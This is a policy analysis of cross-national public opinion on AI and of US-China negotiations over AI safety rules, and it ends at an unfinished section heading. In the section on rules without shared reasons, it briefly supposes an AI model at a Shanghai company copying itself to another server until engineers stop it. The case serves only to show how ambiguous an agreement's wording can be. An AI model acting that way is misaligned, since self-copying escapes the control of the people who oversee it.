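This shows that culture didn't cause the change, but it could still affect how a country reacts to an event such as the arrival of chatbots. The annual Ipsos poll allows a limited check. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, nine in China and five in Britain, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese and German opinion therefore moved in the same direction by similar amounts.

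However, the gap between China and Germany in these figures shrank by only three points in three years. Because it stayed much the same while both countries changed, it probably has a stable cause, which could be culture, national income or the political system.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

The size of the national differences sets a limit on how much any national cause can explain. South Korea and the United States, at opposite ends of Pew's 2025 ranking, show the largest possible effect. Imagine a population that is half American and half South Korean, and count everyone who is mainly concerned as 1 and everyone else as 0. The averages are 0.50 and 0.16, so the average of the whole population is 0.33, and each country lies 0.17 away from it. The variance between the countries is

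0.17² = 0.0289.

For a yes-or-no answer with an average of *p*, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.2211. Differences between the two countries account for 0.0289 of this, or about 13%. The other 87% comes from differences among Americans and among South Koreans.

The share is much smaller for less extreme countries. The same calculation for the United States, Japan and the ten European countries, weighted equally, gives about 2%. Bautista and colleagues applied a statistical model to the answers of about 42,000 people in 29 countries and found shares of 5% to 7% for worry about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery.

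Age can matter more than nationality. If older and younger Greeks were equally numerous, the 41-point gap between them would account for about 18% of the variance in their combined answers. That is a larger share than the gap between Americans and South Koreans accounts for in the combined answers of those two groups.

Differences between countries can be sizeable even when they account for a small share of the variation in concern. In the model that Bautista and colleagues used, a share of 6% means that a typical country lies about 11 percentage points above or below the average. Some of the variation within countries is noise, so a better measure of concern would give a larger national share. But culture would explain only part of that share, because income, trust, the media, the job market and history also contribute to it.

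### Why regressions cannot settle the question

The obvious way to divide it is a regression, which estimates how strongly each cause goes with concern when the others stay the same:

concern = *a* + *b* × income + *c* × trust + *d* × culture + error.

Researchers often predict attitudes from income and trust first, then add a measure of culture, such as individualism, to see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, culture seems unnecessary to the explanation. This order is sensible because researchers would otherwise attribute to culture the effects of every difference between rich and poor countries.

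Controlling for one cause to measure another works badly when the causes are correlated. Rich countries tend to be individualist, and their workers do more office work. Suppose that income and individualism each have a correlation of 0.5 with concern about AI and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Either one alone explains 25% of the differences between countries, and both together explain about 28%, so whichever one the researcher enters second adds only about three percentage points. A team could therefore honestly report that either culture or income hardly matters once it accounts for the other.

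With the correlations in this example, a study would need about 210 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting the second cause's separate contribution. The world has fewer than 200, and Pew's largest survey of AI attitudes covered 37.

Adding individual answers avoids this shortage but can hide the effect of culture. In Jungherr and colleagues' study of support for military AI, differences between the nine countries accounted for 4.8% of the variation. Taking account of individual attitudes, including optimism about AI and readiness to use military force, reduced the variance between countries by 48%. Nearly half of the national differences therefore arose because some countries have more people with certain attitudes, but this doesn't explain why those attitudes are more common there. If culture makes people optimistic about AI, a regression that includes optimism will hide that effect.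 The same applies to trust, which may be partly a product of culture.

Migrants offer a better comparison because they keep their upbringing but enter a new job market and usually read different news. Researchers could ask Americans whose parents came from China the same questions as other Americans of the same age, education and income. If their answers were closer to those of people in China, that would be evidence that families pass on something that shapes these views. The comparison is imperfect because emigrants and their children are not typical of people in the country of origin.

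### What remains for culture

The strongest remaining evidence for a cultural explanation is how comfortable people are with particular machines. The Japanese and South Korean publics are more comfortable than most with driverless cars and surgical robots, even though low trust in institutions should make the Japanese wary of them and fear for jobs should do the same in South Korea. Ageing and long experience with industrial robots may help explain this, but a cultural explanation fits at least as well. It also fits the finding that Chinese respondents want to feel connected with AI much more than Americans do.

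The case for a cultural explanation is weak for fears of catastrophe and loss of control, which matter more for an agreement. The Taiwanese answers count against it, and the differences between Italy and Germany or Japan and South Korea don't follow the usual cultural divisions. Culture may still account for a few percent of the variation among individuals, but nobody has separated its contribution from those of income and political institutions.

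Advisers should not assume that Chinese calm or American worry about AI will last. In three years, Americans under 30 went from being less concerned than their parents' generation to more concerned, and young Chinese people also face a difficult job market.

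## What publics want from international rules, and how far governments follow them

People who worry about AI may not want an international agreement on it, because they would rather their own government act alone or because they distrust any rule that a rival country helped to write. Others may expect great things from AI and still want strict rules for it. Most polls can't show this, because they measure how people feel about AI without making them choose between kinds of regulation.

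In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between proposals whose features varied at random. Lundgren and Tallberg published the results in July 2026 as *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

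### How the experiment worked

Respondents first read a short text about AI in one area, such as policing, which gave about equal space to its benefits and its risks. They then saw two proposals for regulating it side by side. Each proposal had three features:

- **Aim:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms
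- **Level:** national rules, or international rules that many countries agree on

A computer randomly chose each pair of proposals from the eight possible combinations of features, and the two proposals always differed. Respondents chose the one they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Each respondent did this nine times, three times each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Across all respondents, the experiment covers 256,302 proposals.

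Because the selection is random, proposals that aim at safety are just as likely as the others to come from governments and to be international. If people choose them more often, it must be because of that aim.

The main result for each feature is its marginal mean, the share of all proposals with that feature that respondents chose. For safety, this is

marginal mean = safety proposals chosen / safety proposals shown.

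Because respondents chose one proposal from each pair, a feature that nobody cares about has a marginal mean of 50%. Across the seven countries, the marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for author and level were about three points each.

The 12-point gap makes the preference for safety look weaker than it was. In 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so respondents could not express a preference about it, and these pairs pull the marginal mean towards 50%. Let *q* be the share who chose safety when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation. Then

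0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *q* = 0.563,

and *q* is about 0.61. When people had a real choice between safety and innovation, they chose safety about three times in five.

### What the seven publics chose

The next table shows the published results for each country with the same correction applied. Each figure is the percentage of the time respondents chose the first option when the two proposals differed on that feature. An asterisk marks results that chance could explain.

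| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 | 55 | 53 |
| Germany | 68 | 55 | 54 |
| United States | 65 | 52 | 50* |
| South Africa | 62 | 47* | 56 |
| Brazil | 58 | 48 | 54 |
| India | 53* | 51* | 55 |
| China | 51* | 59 | 46 |

The preference for safety was weakest in China. If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.072). But the estimate is precise enough to show that Americans almost certainly favoured safety much more. The true gap in marginal means is probably between zero and about three points in China, compared with 17 points in the United States.

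Five of the seven publics preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences also reflect their country's competitive position. But no public strongly preferred either national or international rules. Even in South Africa, where support for international rules was highest, respondents chose them only 56% of the time.

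Support for international rules was greatest for warfare, where the gap was five points, compared with about two for the workplace and for policing. This makes sense because military drones can strike other countries, while a city's cameras mostly affect its own residents. But Chinese respondents clearly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans were undecided.

Chinese respondents cared less about a proposal's level than about its author. The table below, calculated from the published estimates, shows the percentage of the time people would choose each of four complete proposals over an average alternative.

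| Proposal | China | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, governments, international | 54 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Safety, governments, national | 58 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Innovation, governments, national | 57 | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Innovation, firms, national | 46 | 40 | 35 | 35 |

An international safety agreement written by governments would therefore get above-average support in all four countries. Chinese respondents would prefer the same rules at the national level, but only by four points. This is probably the experiment's most useful result for a negotiator, because it suggests that Chinese public opinion would not be an obstacle to such an agreement.

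Before the experiment, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation", from 1 to 7. Average agreement was highest in China (5.59), followed by the United Kingdom (5.54) and the United States (5.40), and lowest in India (4.77). Chinese respondents agreed most even though they cared least whether rules aim at safety. Many of them may think of regulation as the government directing a technology, which can include speeding it up. They may also tend to agree with survey questions in general, since they gave every proposal higher ratings than people elsewhere did.

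Individuals who saw AI as more of a risk were more likely to want regulation and more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Chinese respondents saw AI as an opportunity more than any other public did, yet they supported regulation most, contrary to what the pattern among individuals would suggest.

Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the choices, but general views on international cooperation did. People who thought their country should work with others, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules for AI. Those who disagreed had almost no preference about the level at which rules are made. A campaign for a treaty might therefore gain more from existing support for cooperation than it would lose from nationalists.

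### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment did not include Japan, and no comparable experiment shows whether the Japanese prefer national or international rules. Germany was the only EU country included, and its results can't stand for the EU because Italians and Germans differ so much in their general concern about AI.

The samples came from online panels, which contain too few people with little education. Lundgren and Tallberg corrected for this with weights, but some respondents in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom had to count about 16 or 17 times as much as an average one, which makes the estimates for those countries less precise. Without the weights, the preference for safety becomes statistically significant in China and India, though it stays weak.

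Many respondents were not paying close attention. One question told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, whatever their actual habits; 39% failed overall, and more than half failed in India. Excluding these people barely changed the results, though preferences became slightly clearer, as one would expect if careless answers mainly add noise.

Asking people to choose between two proposals solves the problem that they use rating scales differently, but sensitive answers can still be risky to give. A Chinese respondent who picks government authorities over technology firms, and national rules over international ones, gives answers that match official policy. She may believe in them, or she may see no reason to take a risk in an online survey.

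The proposals were also much simpler than any real agreement. They had no drawbacks and didn't mention whether rival countries would comply. An American who likes international rules in general might reject a treaty that slows American companies if she suspects Chinese companies are cheating. A Chinese respondent who prefers national rules might accept international ones if they also bound the United States. No question mentioned AI catastrophe or loss of control, so "safety against AI harms" could mean protection from an unfair dismissal as easily as from a runaway system.

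### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The experiment left open which governments would write the international rules. Pew's surveys come closer to that question. In 2025, interviewers asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues report these medians, in percent:

| Regulator | Trust | Don't trust |
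|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 32 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

The EU's lead comes partly from which countries were surveyed. Nine of the 25 belong to the EU, and a median of 54% of people in those nine trusted it to regulate the use of AI, compared with 48% in the other countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, around seven in ten Germans and Dutch trusted the EU to do this, but only around four in ten Greeks and Italians did.

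Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%), and fewer distrusted the EU (40%) than distrusted the United States (47%). Only 13% trusted China. In Japan, 7% trusted China, so a Japanese government that signed an AI agreement visibly led by China would probably struggle to defend it at home.

People in some other countries would accept Chinese leadership more easily. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China on AI than distrusted it. In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. If younger adults keep these views as they age, distrust of China will become less of an obstacle, although opinions of foreign countries can change quickly.

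Pew's 2026 results seem to reverse the order. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China led in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives a broader account of the survey, describing China as more trusted than either rival among 12 countries and regions.

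The 2025 median came from a list that included many European countries, and the 2026 median from a short list of middle-income countries, mostly in Asia, so the difference between them doesn't show that global opinion changed in a year.

Some of the change may still be real. Pew Research Center found in July 2026 that views of China had recently improved and views of the United States had worsened. In most countries surveyed, people now saw China more positively than the United States. People who like a country also tend to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Answers about regulating AI may therefore reflect a country's general reputation more than its AI policy.

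Other polls from 2026 are less favorable to China. Most people in Public First's 15-country survey thought China led the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that confidence in both powers is falling.

No government could lead an agreement that all publics would trust. Most western Europeans distrust the United States on AI and an even larger share distrust China, while the EU is less popular than China in several middle-income countries. Joint sponsorship would make it harder for opponents to portray an agreement as one rival's project. People's high trust in their own governments also suggests that they would accept common rules more readily if national authorities enforced them. National enforcement would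 help least in countries such as Greece, where few people trust their own country to regulate AI.

People who are mainly concerned about AI trust every possible regulator less than people who are mainly excited about it. In Greece, 62% of the excited group trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 30% of the concerned group. The people with the most reason to want an agreement may therefore be the hardest to convince that it would work.

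### Public mood and national policy

If governments simply followed public concern, the countries where people worry most about AI would have the strictest rules. The table compares that expectation with policy in late 2026.

| Place | Public mood | Expected policy | Actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Confident | Few rules | Binding rules for public AI services |
| United States | Worried | Strict rules | Voluntary commitments and informal control of releases |
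| Japan | Pessimistic about AI's benefits, but few are mainly concerned | Some limits | A law that promotes AI |
| EU | Mixed, from worried Italians to calmer Germans | Moderate rules | A precautionary law under pressure to loosen |

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer these services to the public responsible for the content their systems produce. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. These binding rules mostly concern the content the public sees, and a company can develop a powerful model for internal research without falling under them. They therefore don't show that the Chinese government fears losing control of AI more than Washington does.

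American policy is harder to describe because the government has few formal powers over AI and relies on other powers instead. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. An executive order in June had created a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models and explicitly ruled out licensing. Yet that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

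Most Americans seem to want more formal regulation. According to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, which cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, worry that the rules will be too weak exceeds worry that they will be too strict in all 50 states. Of the eight combinations in the conjoint experiment, Americans least liked a national system run by companies and aimed at innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this combination the closest match to current American policy. That description fits the voluntary commitments better than it fits an order to withdraw a model.

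Japan's government aims to make the country the most AI-friendly in the world. Its AI law of June 2025 promotes research and use, and contains no fines. The basic plan that followed in December describes AI as directly linked to industrial competitiveness and national security, and warns that Japan "cannot afford to fall behind". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation contrasts this with a public that expects little from AI and mostly favours stricter regulation.

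The Japanese mismatch may be smaller than it looks. About 40% of non-users in Japan gave "not necessary in my life" as a reason for not using AI, and people who think AI is useless to them have no strong reason to demand limits on it. Demands for rules seem strongest where people can identify a victim. Voice actors and other artists object to a copyright law that lets companies train AI on their work, and proposals in parliament suggest that Japan may move towards regulating sexual deepfakes. The foundation recommends rules of this kind, but it also treats pessimism as an obstacle to adoption and suggests publicizing uncontroversial uses such as disaster relief, so a government that followed its advice would be trying to change public opinion as well as respond to it.

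The EU comes closest to what people in most of the surveyed countries chose. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones and requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties by up to 16 months, mainly to reduce the burden on businesses. In September 2026, however, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, supported slowing AI development and promised to work on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other allies, according to The News International.

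The EU's AI Act also covers publics that differ widely in how much they worry about AI. Italians are far more worried than Germans, so a shared level of worry can't have produced the law.

### How opinion reaches policy

In democracies, elections are the most obvious way for the public to influence policy. In November 2026, American voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that many people blame on data centres. The AI publication Transformer judged that AI decided few races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it.

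An election can therefore change AI policy even when most voters care more about other issues, but the effect is slow and indirect. A voter who wants an international agreement on AI, lower taxes and a tougher border policy has to find a candidate who offers something close to all three. The AI issues in the campaign were also mostly domestic. Anger about electricity bills may lead to a law on data centres, but it gives a president little reason to negotiate with Beijing.

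Politicians can also respond before voters replace them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

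The change among officials coincided with the jump in public concern. Officials may have been responding to voters, but they also read the news and tried the chatbots themselves. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. Officials changed far sooner than elections required, and the change was greatest in the party that had been more sceptical of regulation.

Politicians also influence public opinion through party loyalty. In most of the countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. If a popular leader signs an agreement, some followers will probably come to like it for that reason. A poll taken before the signing would then understate later support among the leader's followers and perhaps overstate it among opponents.

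Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they worry about unrest. Their AI rules reflect this by requiring security assessments for services that could mobilize people. Fear of protest can also make local officials more responsive. In a 2016 study, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third responded publicly, and they were considerably more likely to do so when the request hinted at collective action. Saying that the writer was a loyal party member made much less difference.

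This route should make Beijing attentive to harms that could provoke protests, such as mass layoffs or a wave of AI-enabled fraud. It would do little about risks that few people notice or protest against, such as a future loss of control over AI. If the Chinese government accepts international limits on that risk, it will more likely be because of advice from scientists, or the leadership's own dislike of systems that nobody controls, than because of public pressure.

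The Chinese public also appears to agree with its government more than the American public does with its own. Chinese respondents in the experiment preferred government authority and national rules, which is roughly what they have. This match doesn't show that the government follows the public, since the government may have shaped these views. Changes over time would be more informative. If Beijing began to promote a binding global agreement and Chinese preferences for international rules then rose within months, government influence would be the likelier explanation.

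### Elites and other citizens

Governments may also differ from their publics because the people who run them see AI differently. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had a high income and held a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who met none of these criteria. The elite respondents put less weight on safety, with a gap between safety and innovation 8.5 points smaller than in the other group. Their preference for governments over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules.

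The finding fits the idea that people who gain most from new technology worry less about its risks. A manager can expect AI to make her department more productive, while a call-centre worker may expect it to take his job. But the comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance, and these elites are not policymakers. Most are well-paid professionals, such as engineers and accountants.

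Differences between countries may also explain much of the gap. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample, but only 13% of the American sample. The Indian and Chinese samples also had the most graduates. If education and income were unrelated within each country, about 60% of the elite group would be Indian or Chinese, compared with about 17% of the other group. People in India and China had the weakest preference for safety, whatever their job. Even if every elite respondent held the average view of their country, the safety gap would still be about seven points smaller in the elite group than in the other group.

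That estimate is rough, because it ignores occupation and the survey weights, which reduce the influence of educated Indians. It also doesn't explain why elites prefer government authority, since on the same assumptions that preference would be less than one point stronger. Still, Lundgren and Tallberg don't report adjusting the comparison for country. Until someone compares elites with other citizens within each country, an adviser should be careful about saying that American or European elites care less about AI safety than their fellow citizens.

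The American local officials are a better sample of people who hold power, though only at the lowest level of government. In spring 2023, 74% of them wanted the government to regulate AI, compared with 70% of the general public in a Rethink Priorities poll from about the same time. On this question, the officials did not seem less concerned than the public. But neither survey asked people to weigh safety against innovation, and an official can support regulation while wanting it to be light.

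Hatz and colleagues also found that 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter said they didn't know how it would affect international conflicts or the chance of a war between great powers. National officials who negotiate with other countries have specialists to help them, so they may depend more on a few advisers than on polls or their own views.

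### How well concern predicts a government's stance

Across the four places, public concern is a poor guide to policy. From most to least concerned, the order is roughly the United States, the EU, Japan and China. From most to least binding national rules, it is the EU, China, the United States and Japan. The rank correlation is zero. This is weak evidence, because there are only four cases and the second ranking is partly a matter of judgment. Placing the United States above China, on the grounds that the American government has the power to stop a release, raises the correlation to 0.6.

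Recent American history provides stronger evidence, because policy changed direction twice while public concern hardly moved. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026. President Biden issued an order in October 2023 with new standards for AI safety and security. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his administration then went from promoting lighter regulation to blocking particular models. The change of president explains the first shift, and the second is more likely due to the models' rapidly growing abilities than to any change in public opinion.

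Governments seem to respond more to competition than to what their publics want. In its plan, Japan justifies promoting AI by the danger of falling behind. The European Commission wants to ease the burden on European companies, and Washington treats its most advanced models as strategic goods that it can subject to export controls. These policies are compatible with concern about the dangers of AI, because officials may believe that a country without leading AI companies will have no say in how others use the technology.

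Public concern makes some policies easier for politicians to adopt. An American president who signed an agreement on AI safety would have the support of a worried public that has no general preference for national rules. The Chinese public mildly prefers national rules, but an official campaign for an agreement would probably overcome that preference. Public opinion therefore leaves both governments free to sign an agreement, but neither public is demanding one.

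The best starting points for predicting a government's position are therefore what it would gain or lose compared with its rivals and which officials are in charge. Polls are more useful for predicting how it will defend that position at home. The US government might present an agreement to its public as protection from dangerous AI, while the Chinese government presents the same agreement as proof that China helps to write the world's rules.

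## How states that see the risks differently can write an agreement

Two governments can present the same agreement to their publics in different ways only if each prefers that agreement to none. A simple model shows when both would prefer it, and how much their different views of the risks matter.

### A model of restraint

Suppose two states can either both go ahead with a very powerful AI system or both hold back. Each estimates the chance that going ahead leads to a catastrophe (*p*), the loss it would then suffer (*L*), and the gain it expects from going ahead (*g*), such as faster growth or a stronger army. It prefers joint restraint when

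*p* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose two states both put the loss from a catastrophe at 100 and the gain from not holding back at 6. These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure these quantities. The first state thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so its expected loss is 10, and holding back leaves it 4 better off. The second state puts the chance at 4%, so its expected loss is 4. It refuses to hold back because doing so would leave it 2 worse off.

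The first state can change that by paying the second. If it pays 3, each ends up 1 better off than if both had gone ahead. Any payment between 2 and 4 leaves both better off. Two states that see the risks differently can therefore still agree, even if they wouldn't accept the same terms without a payment.

The second state would also sign without a payment if new evidence raised its estimate above 6%, or if the rule covered so little of what it wanted to build that signing would mean giving up a gain of less than 4. Much of the diplomacy since 2024 has narrowed the subject in this way.

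### Two-level games and "chips for safety"

The model treats each state as one person, but a negotiator also has to satisfy people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each also bargains with its own legislature, ministries, army and companies, any of which may be able to block the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that would be accepted at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

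Suppose the first state's legislature will approve a payment of at most 1.5, but the second state needs at least 2. The deal fails, although both governments want it. If the legislature would instead approve up to 2.5, the limit helps the first state's negotiator, because she can truthfully say that the legislature would reject 3. A narrow win-set makes agreement less likely, but it gets the state better terms if an agreement is reached.

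Public opinion probably doesn't much narrow the range of agreements that governments could get approved at home, since the conjoint experiment found no strong resistance to international rules in China or the United States. Export controls are a much bigger constraint, because they involve Congress, the security agencies and the chip industry.

The best-known proposal for a trade is "chips for safety", in which the United States would let China buy more advanced AI chips and China would accept limits on dangerous AI systems. Beijing wants fewer export controls. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), one of China's aims at the May 2026 summit was to prevent new ones.

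Critics object that chips, unlike money, make it easier to build the systems that the agreement is meant to limit. In the model, a delivery worth 3 to the second state might raise its gain from going ahead, from 6 to 8. It would then lose 4 instead of 2 by holding back, so the delivery would no longer be enough. China would also keep the chips if it later broke its promise.

Renting out computing power would solve part of this problem, because an American company can cut off a customer's access. But in mid-November 2026, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

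It is also unclear how much China would concede in exchange for the chips on offer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the trade talks, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence. He thinks they are trying to build their own supply instead. If so, Washington's best offer is becoming less valuable to China. But the companies may have ordered few H200s because the chip isn't good enough, in which case offering a better one might still win concessions.

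The two governments haven't tested any of this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that they kept export controls out of the September talks.

Trade concessions may be a safer incentive, since lower tariffs on soybeans or toys don't help anyone train a model. The AI dialogue began within the trade talks, where the governments have also proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks both sides may want to build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm goods. There is no sign so far that either side has offered a tariff cut in return for a promise on AI safety.

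### Rules without shared reasons

A drafter who can't pay can try to write a rule that each state accepts for its own reasons. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorized agreements". People who disagree about first principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. One member of a canteen committee may want a meatless Monday to spare animals and another to save money, and both can vote for it without discussing ethics.

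Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, arguing that people worried about today's AI harms and people worried about far more powerful future systems could support some of the same policies without settling which worry matters more. Governments could do the same. The United States, China and the European Union might all want companies to test models before release, the United States to keep the models from helping terrorists, China to keep them from causing disorder, and the EU because it expects any risky product to pass a test.

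Difficulties arise in cases that the text doesn't cover. Suppose a model at a company in Shanghai copies itself to a second server in the same building, and engineers stop it within the hour. A government that signed because it feared losing control of AI would call this an incident, but one that signed to hear about attacks would not. Parties could normally settle such a disagreement by looking at the rule's purpose, but these governments never agreed on one.

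The best remedy is to list concrete events and meet regularly to revise the list. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar for their navies in 1972. The Incidents at Sea Agreement barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and specified which signals to use when ships were close. It did not settle where each side's ships had a right to be. The two navies met every year to review the latest complaints, so they could deal with cases nobody had foreseen.

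### Harms that both sides fear

States can also begin with the dangers that worry all of them, the obvious one being misuse by criminals and terrorists. Bessent said in May 2026 that the coming talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed narrow projects, such as comparing safety evaluation methods or rehearsing a crisis together.

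But states that fear the same harm may not have to give up the same amount to prevent it. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. The strongest American models are closed, so China would give up much more under a rule to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University seems to have this in mind when she warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. In the model's terms, the two states may agree on *p* and *L* and still disagree because *g* differs.

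### A shared assessment first

Governments could also try to agree on the size of the danger before they write rules. If evidence led both states in the model to estimate the risk at 7%, each would expect a loss of 7, which is more than the gain of 6, so both would accept restraint without a payment.

Joint science could also prevent an agreement. If both states ended up at 5%, neither would want restraint, and they would lose the deal that a payment could have bought. A government that is already alarmed therefore takes a risk by making an agreement wait for joint science, although losing the deal would do no harm if the danger really is small.

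An assessment also takes time. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and agreed on the first binding national targets for emissions in 1997. A similar delay for AI would last until the mid-2030s. But AI already has an international assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations relied on it in May 2026 when it warned about losing control of AI.

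### Misunderstanding or disagreement?

The best approach depends partly on what stands in the way. In the 2020 paper *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, including researchers in Beijing, argued that misunderstandings block cooperation more than differences in values do. For example, Western writers often wrongly described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen. The group also argued that people can cooperate on practical matters even where their values differ. They recommended translating more documents, exchanging researchers and holding conferences in more places.

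This view is partly right. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, covers both safety and security, so negotiators who use it can be talking about different things. The surveys also partly support this view, because they show that the two publics are closer on existential risk than they appear in the usual headline figures.

Diplomats also have a reason to blame disputes on misunderstanding, since it is the politest explanation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November 2026 that the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) likewise recommends the dialogue as a way to reduce misjudgment. Such statements are therefore weak evidence that misunderstanding is the real problem.

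Understanding a rival better does not always create trust. Before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators claimed that the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). That fear may not have been the main motive, but former American officials did value the talks partly for what they would reveal about China's advances and weaknesses, so a Chinese official who read their arguments carefully might become more suspicious.

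### Geneva and the nuclear understanding, 2024

The first official talks on AI between China and the United States took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the two sides had different priorities. The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks and misuse, and complained about misuse by China. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America, protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

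Part of this failure could count as evidence for ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, because an agreed agenda and a list of participants would have prevented some of the mismatch. But China also wanted chips that the United States didn't want it to have, and both governments understood that disagreement perfectly well.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need the same view of AI to agree on this. For example, one leader may fear that a machine would misread a radar signal, while the other may fear losing his authority over the decision.

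The understanding also required neither side to give up much. The United States had already made this commitment on its own in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia in May 2024 to match it. Xi is very unlikely ever to have planned to delegate the decision to software. In the model, *g* was close to zero, so even a slight fear of catastrophe was enough for an agreement.

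The wording leaves a lot open. Suppose an AI system gives an officer a false warning that missiles will land in eight minutes, and the president orders a counterstrike because of it. A human made the decision, so nobody has broken the understanding, even though an AI error led to the strike. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed closing such gaps with detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk, and bringing in Britain, France and Russia. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the parties to agree on specific red lines.

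### Beijing, May 2026

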